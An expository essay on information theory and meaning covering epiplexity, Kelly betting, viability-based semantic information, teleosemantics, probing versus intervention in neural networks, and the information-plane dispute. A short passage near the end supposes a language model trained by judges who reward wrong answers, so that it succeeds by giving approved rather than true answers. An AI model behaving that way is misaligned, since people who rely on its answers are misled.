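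This suggests an answer to the AlphaZero puzzle. An observer with a moderate amount of computing time cannot examine every continuation or repeat the training, so the best available description of strong play may be a large network. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the computation created the information, but they did not measure AlphaZero's epiplexity. The answer also depends on the time limit, because an observer with enough time to repeat the training could describe AlphaZero's games with the short training program, and the games would then have low epiplexity.

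Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that generates market crises. A learner who sees only the simulated prices has to discover patterns such as falling prices that force further sales. If the learner also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices given that code can fall sharply.

Whether ordinary data have high epiplexity is an experimental question. Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. But their proof guarantees growth only in proportion to the logarithm of the data's size, and for a trillion bits that logarithm is about 40.

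### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so researchers look for the best neural network instead. Storing all its parameters would usually take far more bits than describing the training that produced them. The prequential code describes the training by having the sender and receiver train identical networks as the data arrive. Its total length is the area under the loss curve, the graph of average surprisal during training.

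This total code length covers the data as well as the network. To isolate the network's share, researchers subtract the code length of the same data under the finished network, which leaves the area between the loss curve and its final level.

Suppose a network learns to predict the weather from the warning light. Its average surprisal is 1 bit a day for 10 days, 0.7 for the next 10, 0.5 for the next 20, and 0.469 after that. The estimate is

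10 × 0.531 + 10 × 0.231 + 20 × 0.031 = 8.2 bits

For coin tosses, the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero. For a simple repeating pattern, the loss falls almost immediately, and the estimate is small. The estimate is largest when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

This method is only a heuristic. Both the total code length and the length that researchers subtract from it may be longer than necessary, so the difference could be too high or too low. There is also no message of that length from which a receiver could reconstruct the network. Even if a program of the estimated length exists, it may exceed the time limit.

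*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method in which a teacher network guides a student network. The teacher usually trains on real data. At each step, the student generates a list of candidate examples from random numbers shared by the sender and receiver. The sender chooses one so that, on average, the chosen examples follow the teacher's probabilities, and transmits only its position in the list. The receiver regenerates the same example, and both train their copies of the student on it. The receiver never needs the teacher or the real data.

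The cost of each step is roughly the divergence D(Q‖P) of the student's probabilities P from the teacher's probabilities Q. For example, suppose the teacher gives the warning light a 10% chance of being wrong and the student, like the overconfident forecaster, gives it 1%. Encoding one day's result exactly still costs 0.677 bits on average, but choosing a suitable example from the student's own candidates costs about 0.208. If the student learns the correct rate, exact encoding still costs 0.469 bits a day, while the cost of choosing an example falls almost to zero. (There is a small overhead for each message, which large batches make negligible.)

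Qiu and colleagues tested this on networks with 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens. It took 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code. For language models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the total was around 1 bit per parameter. Larger networks also needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, even when they had 100 times as many parameters, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much a network has learned.

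The teacher-student code has its own limits. It describes the student, which only approximates the teacher. Its length also never decreases, so it includes information that the student learned early and later forgot. When Qiu and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the code kept growing as the networks memorised details. They therefore used each dataset only once when comparing structure across datasets.

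Finzi and colleagues report that the loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger than the stricter teacher-student estimate, but the two usually rank similar datasets in much the same order. The teacher-student method takes 2 to 10 times as long. Both estimates depend on how well the researchers have chosen the network and its training settings, and someone might always find a shorter program.

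### Simple rules with different results

Elementary cellular automata show how data from equally short programs can differ in epiplexity. An automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three binary values have eight combinations, so a table of eight bits specifies the rule.

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps, given their starting state.

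| Rule | Behaviour | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Regular and repeating | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparently random | Hardly falls | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

The starting state determines the final state under all three rules, so the final state's Shannon entropy given the starting state is zero. Rule 30's output was nevertheless noise to the transformers, while rule 54 produced patterns that they could gradually learn.

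More computing power can also reduce epiplexity. In another experiment with rule 54, some transformers predicted the state after 64 steps directly, while others also predicted intermediate states. With a small computing budget, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and epiplexity rose as those networks learned more patterns. Above a certain budget, predicting the intermediate states gave the shorter description, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think that these networks had found the short rule and were applying it repeatedly. If so, a network that has learned the exact rule has lower epiplexity than one that relies on many approximations, and higher epiplexity doesn't always mean better understanding.

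Predicting data may also require abilities that were not used to create it. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first, but a reader has to work it out from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested this with sequences of eight symbols, generated from a table of probabilities for the next symbol. They showed transformers part of the table and hid the rest. The networks learned to use the visible part and to infer the hidden part from the sequence. Epiplexity was higher than when the table was fully visible or fully hidden, because the networks needed both skills.

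### Chess, text and images

The total entropy of a dataset is the same whichever part comes first, since H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y), but the order can matter for a learner with limited time. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on Lichess chess games in two formats. One gave the moves before the final board position, so the network could predict the position just by keeping track of the pieces. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to work out moves that could have led to it. With enough computing power, the position-first format had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity.

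The researchers then trained the networks from each format further on two new tasks. The two did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the network trained on the positions-first format was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. The researchers take this as evidence that it had learned more reusable structure.

However, the training formats could also explain the position-first network's advantage in the judging task, where a network sees a board position and then predicts its value. The position-first network had already practised making predictions from a complete position, whereas the moves-first network had never had to predict anything after one. The advantage disappeared on the puzzles, which consisted of sequences of moves. The result is consistent with a benefit from higher epiplexity, but it doesn't separate that benefit from familiarity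 with the format.

Finzi and colleagues also compared English web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using the teacher-student method and networks with up to 160 million parameters. The main text and appendix give 5 billion tokens for each dataset, which fits the stated computing budget, but a figure caption gives 1 billion. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information overall, but more than 99% of it was unpredictable detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Qiu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later confirmed that text has more learnable structure than images.

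For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues combined the loss-curve method with scaling laws, formulas that other researchers had fitted to the losses of many models. For a very large model, the loss after training on D tokens is about E + (D₀/D)^β, where E, D₀ and β are constants for a type of data. The area above the final loss is then

β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

For language, β is about 0.285, so doubling the text increases the estimate by about 64%. With a trillion tokens and unlimited computing power, the formula gives about 90 billion bits for language and 5 billion for images of 32 by 32 pixels. The comparison depends on how researchers divide images into tokens, since using tokens that represent larger visual patterns instead of pixels increases the image estimate considerably.

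These results may help explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks. But text and images differ in many ways besides epiplexity, and comparing a few types of data cannot show which difference is responsible.

### The same number for different knowledge

Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content". One network could learn as many bits about chess openings as another learns about the weather. Swapping "rain" and "dry" throughout the training data would not change the average loss curve, so it would not change the estimated epiplexity.

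*Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) identifies a related problem in an approximation to epiplexity that other researchers designed for training image networks. The approximation gives higher scores to representations that spread information evenly over many directions. The paper proves that two representations can get the same score even though a linear classifier performs perfectly with one and no better than chance with the other.

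For example, one representation of the four animals might use two binary digits to record whether an animal is a bird and whether its name begins with "s". Another might keep the digit for "s" but use the other to separate the robin and the salmon from the sparrow and the trout. Both representations place the animals at the corners of a square, so the animals are equally spread out in each. But in the second, being a bird is the exclusive-or of the two digits, so a linear predictor can extract no usable information about it.

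Vivekananda and colleagues also trained networks on the 1.28 million images in ImageNet and used a separate, fixed network to test how predictable each trained network's representations were. With one training objective, the fixed network removed 84% of the prediction error, but a linear classifier identified only 3.3% of the images correctly. With another, it removed only 19% of the error, but the classifier identified 7.0% correctly. Predictability was a poor guide to which representation was more useful for classification, although all the networks had trained only briefly and the experiment tested an approximation of epiplexity.

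The mutual information between a system's internal state W and a chosen feature Z of its environment, written I(W;Z), measures how much the system has learned about Z. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) uses I(W;Z) alongside the description-length version of epiplexity, without assuming that the two are equal. Suppose a town's warning light has one of four equally likely error rates, and Z is the actual rate. A network can learn at most 2 bits about Z, however many bits it takes to describe the network. Researchers must choose Z before they can calculate I(W;Z), just as they must choose a relevance variable to use the bottleneck method. Takahashi and Hayashi also point out that high epiplexity does not guarantee that an agent will achieve its goals.

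## The view that information has meaning only when a system uses it

Some researchers think a state has meaning, rather than mere correlation with something, only for a system that acts on it and has something at stake. Someone who walks past the warning light and someone who has bet on the weather receive the same 0.531 bits, but only the bettor can gain or lose from that information.

### Betting on the weather

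Mutual information matters to engineers because it limits the rate of reliable communication, but reaching that limit requires long codes. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, gave it an interpretation that involves no coding. In his example, a gambler has a private wire that reports the results of chance events, such as baseball games, while other people still accept bets at the original odds. If the wire is always right and the odds are even, the gambler can double the money each time by betting all of it.

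If the wire is sometimes wrong, betting everything gives the highest average return but eventually leads to ruin, because a single loss takes all the money. Suppose the gambler bets only a fraction ℓ of it each time. A win multiplies the money by 1 + ℓ and a loss multiplies it by 1 − ℓ. If the wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p, the long-run growth rate, in doublings per bet, is

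G = q log₂(1 + ℓ) + p log₂(1 − ℓ)

The best fraction to bet is q − p. For the warning light this is 80%, and the growth rate is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531, which equals the mutual information. Kelly proved that the growth rate and the mutual information are equal whenever the odds match the probabilities of the outcomes.

Suppose someone rewires the light so that it comes on in dry weather, without telling the gambler. The mutual information is still 0.531 bits, but the gambler wins only one bet in ten, and the growth rate is 0.1 × 0.848 − 0.9 × 2.322 = −2.005, a loss of about three quarters of the money per bet. A gambler who knew about the rewiring would bet the other way and restore the growth rate to 0.531. Lu's measure also gave −2.005 bits when a town's convention did not match its light, but only after someone had written the convention down as a truth function. Here, how the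 gambler bets takes the place of the convention.

In general, the gambler can divide the money among all the possible outcomes, putting a share a(x|y) on outcome x after signal y. At fair odds, the growth rate is

G = H(X) − average of log₂ 1/a(x|y)

The second term is a cross-entropy, the quantity that language models minimise in training, so this gambler's wealth grows faster exactly when their predictions improve.

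The link between bits and money is less direct in other situations. Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the better bet each week, and with the warning light he would gain 80 cents a week on average. Erkip and Cover (1998), in *The Efficiency of Investment Information*, note that in investment markets generally, mutual information is only an upper limit on the extra growth. For example, the light is worth nothing to an investor who cannot bet on anything connected with the weather.

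### Information that a system needs to survive

A bacterium's goal is less obvious than a gambler's. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object that utilities, distortion functions and prediction targets come from outside the system, so information that serves such a goal has meaning for the scientist who chose the goal, not for the system. They propose survival as a goal that a system has in its own right.

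Their definition divides the world into a system X and its environment Y, and considers how well the system still exists after some time τ. A viability function V measures this. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use the negative of the system's entropy at that time:

V = −H(X at time τ)

Very few arrangements of matter are alive. By one estimate, the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have about 2^46,000,000 possible arrangements for every one that makes a living bacterium. A bacterium with high entropy is therefore almost certainly dead. But low entropy does not guarantee survival, and it does not distinguish a human from a rhinoceros.

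To find out whether information matters to the system, we scramble it. We replace the joint probabilities p(x,y) with p(x)p(y), which amounts to placing each system in a randomly chosen environment, and then let events take their course. The value of the information is the viability that the system loses:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Swapping rocks between fields barely changes how many have crumbled a year later. But if birds have stored food and we move them to random parts of a forest, they cannot find it, and more of them die.

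Some of the information that a bird has about the forest may be useless to it. To separate the useful part, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use partial scrambling. A function φ merges some states of the environment, so that the system can no longer respond to the differences between them:

p_φ(x|y) = p(x|φ(y))

The amount of semantic information is the smallest mutual information that any such merging can leave without changing viability:

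S = min over φ of I_φ(X;Y), with V_φ = V

The content of a system's state x is then the probability of each state of the environment given x, under the merging that achieves this minimum.

In their worked example, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle one. The agent's internal record of the food's exact location carries log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The agent moves towards the food and eats it on coming within one place of it. If the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat immediately, so merging these three places in the record does the agent no harm. Merging any others would sometimes send it the wrong way. The merged states have probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which gives 1.37 bits of semantic information. The other 0.95 bits are meaningless to the agent. After the merging, a record of "place 2" occurs equally often with food in places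 2, 3 and 4, so its content is only that food is within reach.

### Foragers and bacteria

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also apply the procedure to information that a system acquires over time. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, tested this version on a simulated forager, measuring viability by its expected lifetime. The forager detects food within a distance R, heads towards it, and collects it once it is within a smaller distance r. The researchers added noise to the forager's sense of direction and simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels.

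Lifetimes hardly changed until the noise reached a threshold, and then fell sharply. This is because, if r is half of R, a forager up to 30 degrees off course will still pass close enough to collect food at the edge of its range. An error spread evenly over 30 degrees on either side covers a sixth of the circle, so the forager needs only log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits about the direction. The threshold was the same for four different ways of searching for food.

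However, even noise below that level shortened lifetimes slightly, because a forager that is a little off course has to travel further. The original definition allows no loss of viability, so it would count even this extra precision as semantic, and an exact direction takes infinitely many bits to specify. *Semantic Information in MC* (Brand, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore allowed viability to fall by up to 10%. Its simulated bacterium could count up to nine units of food nearby, and it kept moving in the same direction as long as the count did not fall. When food was scarce, a bacterium that could count only to three survived nearly as often as one that could count to nine. When there was more food, it had to count to four to do nearly as well. The tolerance is necessary in practice, but the researcher's choice of tolerance partly determines which bits count as meaningful.

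The choice of viability function raises the same problem. Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as coming from within the system, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert defend choosing survival because it applies to any physical system and is necessary for almost any other goal. This argument works well for a forager, but less well for things that are not alive. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* proposes judging artificial cells by whether they complete a predefined task, which brings back the outside purpose that the definition was meant to avoid.

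### Harmful information and false information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that their theory allows for misrepresentation, which was a problem for the theories based on probabilities alone. They suggest that information misrepresents the world when its value is negative, because the system would do better without it. We can test this on the gambler by treating the growth rate as viability. If we scramble the light so that it is unrelated to the weather, a gambler who keeps betting 80% on it wins half the time.

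| | Gambler reads the light correctly | Gambler has it backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Growth rate with the actual light | 0.531 | −2.005 |
| Growth rate with a scrambled light | −0.737 | −0.737 |
| Value of the information | 1.268 | −1.268 |

This distinguishes the two gamblers, which mutual information could not do. But the value is an average, so it does not identify individual false alarms. When the light comes on during a dry day, the first gambler loses money, although the light's information is valuable overall. Information can also be harmful without being false. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it. Its information has negative value, but the fault may be entirely in its steering, with a perfectly accurate sensor.

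### Function and error

Teleosemantics, a family of philosophical theories from the 1980s, explains error in single cases by biological function. On the usual account, an organ's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. A diseased heart still has this function even if it cannot perform it. In the same way, a mental state can have the function of corresponding to something even when that thing is not there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* compares several versions.

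In Ruth Millikan's version, what a state means depends on the systems that use it, which she calls its consumers. A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. The consumer of its visual state is the system that catches prey, and this system helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped. The state therefore means that there is food there, and it is false when the frog snaps at an inedible pellet. A signal does not have to be reliable to have meaning. Beavers dive when another beaver slaps the water with its tail, and the splash can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms, as long as diving has saved enough beavers.

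The main objection is that natural selection does not settle which function determines a state's meaning. The frog's ancestors survived both because they responded to small, dark, moving things and because those things were nutritious. Karen Neander argues that the frog's eyes cannot detect nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured them for responding to it. On her theory, the frog's state means only that something small, dark and moving is present, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no error.

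Paul Pietroski's example of imaginary creatures called kimu shows how the theories differ. A mutation enables some kimu to see red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, although the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would run towards a red flag amid a pack of them. Millikan accepts this result. On Neander's theory, the state means red. Other philosophers think that the content of such simple states is indeterminate, but that answer is less attractive for human beliefs.

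Another objection uses Donald Davidson's thought experiment about Swampman, an exact copy of Davidson that forms by chance in a swamp. Swampman has no history of selection, so on these theories his thoughts are not about anything, even though he talks exactly as Davidson would. Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid this problem by considering only what a system's information does from now on. Defenders of teleosemantics reply that intuitions about practically impossible coincidences are a poor guide to what content is. Something that talks as if its thoughts have content may still lack it, just as a liquid that looks like water may not be water.

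The philosopher Nicholas Shea offers a compromise. He defines a system's task functions as outcomes that it produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. That process can be evolution, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the system's persistence. Because Shea includes learning, his theory can apply to neural networks, which have no evolutionary history. A task function determines which outputs count as successes, and correct representation is supposed to explain those successes. Frances Egan objects that Shea can assign a representation one specific content only by considering what is useful to the people giving the explanation. If she is right, content is a helpful way of describing a system and not a further fact about it.

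### Encoded information that a network does not use

Under all these theories, a state has meaning only if it affects what the system does. A probe cannot test this, so researchers have to change a network's activity and see whether its behavior changes, as Balcells and colleagues did with belief states.

In a well-known early study from 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes, they could tell from the model's activity which player held each square. When they changed that activity to encode a different piece on one square, the model's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. The model was therefore using the encoded board to predict moves.

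*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes another approach, by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, that removes a property instead of changing it. They used a linear probe to find the direction that encodes a feature, deleted that direction, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

Recent studies have found many properties that are easy to decode but have little effect on a model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked in four models for the relation between a concept and the broader one above it. Linear decoding was accurate in roughly 50% to 90% of cases. A separate score for how much the same directions controlled the models' word predictions was between 0.35 and 0.7 in most settings. Two Llama models did fairly well on both measures, but Qwen3 14B often had reasonable accuracy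 and low control.

*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) found a wider gap between what can be decoded from a model and what affects its answers. In models that process speech, a speaker's emotion could be decoded from activity outside the directions that directly determine the answer. Replacing this activity with the corresponding activity from another recording had an effect of at most 0.021 on the answers. In one test, replacing the part along the answer directions had an effect of up to 0.498. But at layer 20 in that test the two effects were about equal, so the result depends on the layer.

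*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied written reasoning, in which a model may mention several candidate answers before giving its final one. Replacing the model's internal state with one from a mention of another candidate changed which candidate it mentioned next. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without replacement. The researchers ran this exploratory test after their planned one failed its own checks, and they draw no causal conclusion from it.

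In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can read and what affects the answer. A probe could read the count from some parts of the final layer, although replacing them did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing some parts changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count from them. Researchers still need such experiments if they inspect the probe itself, because *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that the features most closely aligned with a probe for truth were not necessarily the ones that affected a language model's behaviour.

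An intervention can show that a system uses a state without showing what the state is about. Suppose a shop's awning opens whenever a warning light is on. Switching the light on by hand opens the awning, which shows that the awning uses the light's state. But that state carries information about both rain and wet streets, and the experiment cannot show which of the two it is about. If the light comes on because street cleaners have wet the street on a dry day, whether the light is in error depends on what the awning is for.

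### What a trained model has at stake

It is unclear what purpose, if any, a language model's states serve. Taken literally, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition suggests that they serve none. A trained model's parameters stay the same whether its answers are good or bad, so scrambling its information about a prompt would not affect its survival over the next hour. Over a few years it might, because companies replace models that perform badly, but then the meaning of a model's states would depend on the period we chose.

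A definition of meaning could drop the requirement that information help a system survive. *Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) proposes a measure of whether information has causal power in a system, living or not, without giving viability a primary role. The encoded Othello board would then easily count as meaningful. But causal power alone cannot explain error, because the bets of a gambler who reads the light backwards depend on it just as much as the bets of one who reads it correctly.

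The training loss is a more promising candidate. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that the loss plays the part that natural selection plays for animals, so the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing the loss. This standard of success does not depend on an observer's interests, and it fits Shea's account, which includes learning. But a model in its initial training succeeds by predicting text, whether or not the text is true. In Kelly's terms, its predictions about the weather are bets on what people will write about the weather. If most writers repeat the same mistake, a model that repeats it too is working properly.

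*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's suggestion that text prediction alone does not seem to give a model functions that involve the world, but that later training to match its outputs to the facts might. After such training, a state that leads the model to answer "It is raining" could be false because it is dry outside.

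However, the training signal often comes from people who judge the answers and can be wrong. As long as they reward true answers, we can describe the model's function either as giving true answers or as giving answers that the judges approve. This is the frog's problem again, because both descriptions fit every success during training and differ only over what counts as a mistake. The difference would be clear if the judges had the warning light's convention backwards and rewarded the model for answering "rain" on dry days. The model would then succeed at the task its training had stabilised, but anyone who relied on its answers would be in the position of the gambler who loses 2.005 bits per bet.

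## Whether mutual information can be measured inside a trained network

We can calculate the exact figure of 0.531 bits for the warning light because we know how often each kind of weather occurs with each state of the light. Nobody knows the equivalent frequencies for a layer of a neural network, where the activity consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers and almost never repeats. Yet several views about meaning depend on measurements from real networks. For example, we can't tell whether a network keeps only what its task requires without knowing how much information each layer retains about its input. Researchers have published many such figures since 2017, but there is good reason to think most of them measure something other than mutual information.

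### The determinism problem

Suppose we pick one of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and give it to a network. In most networks, the same input always produces the same activity. If every image also produces a different pattern in some layer, anyone who sees the pattern can work out which image it came from, and no uncertainty remains. With X as the image and T as the layer's activity,

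I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = log₂ 60,000 − 0 = 15.9 bits

This figure is the same for every such layer and does not change with training. Pimentel and colleagues' proof about BERT uses similar reasoning.

*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) explains that most networks produce different patterns for different items in a dataset, for almost every setting of their parameters. A layer's information about the inputs and its information about the correct labels, the two quantities in the bottleneck objective, then cannot change during training.

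If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information can be infinite, because a single number with unlimited decimal places can carry unlimited information. Computers round their numbers, but a layer of 100 neurons with 16 bits each still has 2^1,600 possible patterns, so rounding will seldom give two images the same pattern.

Mutual information can be finite and can change as a network learns if the network adds random noise to its own activity or if its neurons have only a few possible values.

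### How bins and noise produce a number

In ordinary networks, researchers usually sort each neuron's activity into bins and treat all values in the same bin as identical, so that the measured mutual information changes during training. Suppose a neuron responds to eight equally likely images. Before training, its activities are 0.06, 0.18, 0.31, 0.43, 0.56, 0.68, 0.81 and 0.93. After training, they form two clusters, one at 0.02, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.17 and the other at 0.82, 0.87, 0.92 and 0.97. All eight values are different in both cases, so without binning, the mutual information between image and activity is 3 bits both before and after training.

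| Width of bins | Estimate before training | Estimate after training | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| No bins | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Whether the neuron seems to have lost information depends on the bins, which the analyst chooses and which are not part of the network. Another common method adds noise to the activity only when calculating the estimate. Noise blurs nearby values together, so its strength affects the estimate just as bin width does.

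These estimates also lack some basic properties of mutual information. If we halved all the neuron's activities and doubled the weights that the next layer applies to them, the network's output would not change, but the estimate could fall because more values would share a bin. Geiger points out that the estimates can also violate the data-processing inequality, under which processing cannot add information. If a later layer spread the two clusters out again, the estimate with bins of 0.25 would rise from 1 bit to 2.

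### The information-plane dispute

In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that training a deep network amounts to solving a bottleneck problem, in which each layer should keep what predicts the label and discard the rest. They suggested plotting each layer as a point on an "information plane", whose axes are the layer's mutual information with the input and with the label.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, charted how much information each layer held about the input and the label in small networks that sorted 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes. To estimate this information, they divided the range of the neurons' outputs, from −1 to 1, into 30 bins. They trained 50 networks from different random starting points, and all of them followed similar paths. The layers gained information about the label during the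 first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over the thousands of passes that followed.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this second phase, which they called compression, to randomness in the training method. Each update uses a random batch of examples, and once the error is small, the differences between batches outweigh the general trend. They believed compression was largely why deep networks avoid overfitting, which means fitting accidental details of the training data. If they were right, a chart of two information measures would explain why deep learning works.

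However, the real mutual information between these layers and the 4,096 patterns is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits throughout training. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) recalculated the estimates with smaller and smaller bins and found that the curves approached this constant. The apparent compression must therefore have come from the binning.

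In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) attribute the compression phase to the original networks' use of the tanh function, which flattens out near −1 and 1. As training makes the weights larger, more of a neuron's outputs fall into the bins at the two ends, until the neuron's estimated information is about 1 bit. ReLU, which many practical networks use instead, replaces negative values with zero but has no upper limit. When Saxe and colleagues switched to ReLU, the compression phase disappeared. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in a larger network trained on MNIST, using a different estimator.

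They also tested the rest of the theory and found that networks that used the whole dataset for every update, rather than random batches, compressed about as much as the others. Some networks did well on new data without compressing, while others compressed and did badly. The idea behind the theory was partly right, though, because networks did reduce their information about inputs that were irrelevant to the task, even while their total information about the input increased. This happened while they were learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards.

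The counterexamples also depend on a choice of bins. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used bins that adjust to the range of each network's activity, and found compression in ReLU networks that had not appeared with fixed bins. This weakens the claim that ReLU networks do not compress, but it does not show that the original theory is right, since changing the bins cannot change the true mutual information of a noiseless network.

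Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the problem by building noise into the network, adding it to every hidden neuron during both training and use. The mutual information was therefore finite and described what the network actually did. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) emphasises that earlier researchers had added noise only when they made the measurement. A small amount of noise made no difference to performance. On MNIST, networks with and without it both made about 50 errors on the validation images.

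With this set-up, the small tanh network from the 2017 study did compress, because inputs from the same class moved closer together until the noise made them hard to tell apart. Binned estimates for ordinary networks followed the same clustering, which explains why the original charts looked so orderly. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights to prevent tight clusters, compression almost vanished, and accuracy on new data was 98% instead of 97%. The difference is small, but the theory predicted that accuracy would be lower without compression.

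Even when noise is built into the network, the analyst must choose how much, and that choice affects how the mutual information changes. In a one-neuron example with weak noise, the information fell as inputs of the same class merged. With strong noise, those inputs were indistinguishable from the start, so the information only rose as the two classes separated.

Geiger's review of 20 studies found that five observed no compression and nine had mixed results. It concludes that the evidence against a causal link between compression and performance on new data is stronger than the evidence for one. Geiger still considers the charts useful as pictures of geometry, if readers know how the researchers made the estimates. That is a much weaker basis for a theory of meaning, because clusters can show which inputs a layer treats alike but do not measure an amount of information that we can compare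 across networks.

### How much information a sample can certify

In a network with built-in noise, mutual information exists, but researchers still have to estimate it from a limited number of examples. They often look for a lower bound, a figure that the true value almost certainly exceeds. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no method can guarantee a large one without making assumptions about the data. Suppose a method's lower bound is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the source. For any source, and any number of samples N of at least 50, the bound that it produces will be no greater than

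2 ln N + 5

at least 96% of the time. The unit here is the nat, which uses natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.

The proof relies on the fact that a sample says little about how many outcomes it has missed. Imagine drawing 1,000 items from an unknown source and finding that they are all different. The source might contain infinitely many items, but it might also contain only 100 million, because 1,000 draws from that many would be all different about 99.5% of the time. A cautious observer cannot rule out the smaller source, so they cannot certify an entropy above log₂ 100,000,000 = 26.6 bits. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so it faces the same obstacle. (The theorem's own limit for 1,000 samples is 27.1 bits.)

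The number of samples needed, N, grows exponentially with the mutual information to be certified. Certifying 100 nats, or 144 bits, requires 2 ln N + 5 ≥ 100, which means about 4 × 10²⁰ samples. A million samples can certify at most 33 nats. This limit matters for images and long texts, where the mutual information may be hundreds of bits, but not for a property such as part of speech, whose entropy is only 3 or 4 bits.

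The theorem rules out guarantees that hold for every possible source, but it still allows good estimates. Goldfeld and colleagues could prove their estimator accurate because they knew exactly what noise they had added. But to guarantee an error within 10% of the range on one of their charts, they would have needed 4 billion samples. They used 4 million and checked that adding more did not change the result. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies with trained predictors and taking the difference. This worked better than existing lower bounds in their experiments on artificial data, but the estimate may be too high or too low.

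### Better estimates and worse representations

Some researchers have trained networks to maximise an estimate of mutual information, hoping this would produce useful representations. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) examined whether mutual information was responsible for the success of these methods. One network received the top half of an MNIST digit and another received the bottom half. Training increased the estimated mutual information between their outputs. The researchers then tested how well a linear classifier could identify the digit from the first network's output.

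In one experiment, researchers used networks that are always reversible, so the true mutual information between the two outputs stayed at its maximum throughout training. Both the estimate and the classifier's accuracy still increased. The researchers then trained a reversible network to make the classifier's job as hard as possible, and accuracy fell below the 85% that a linear classifier achieves on the raw pixels, even though the mutual information was still at its maximum.

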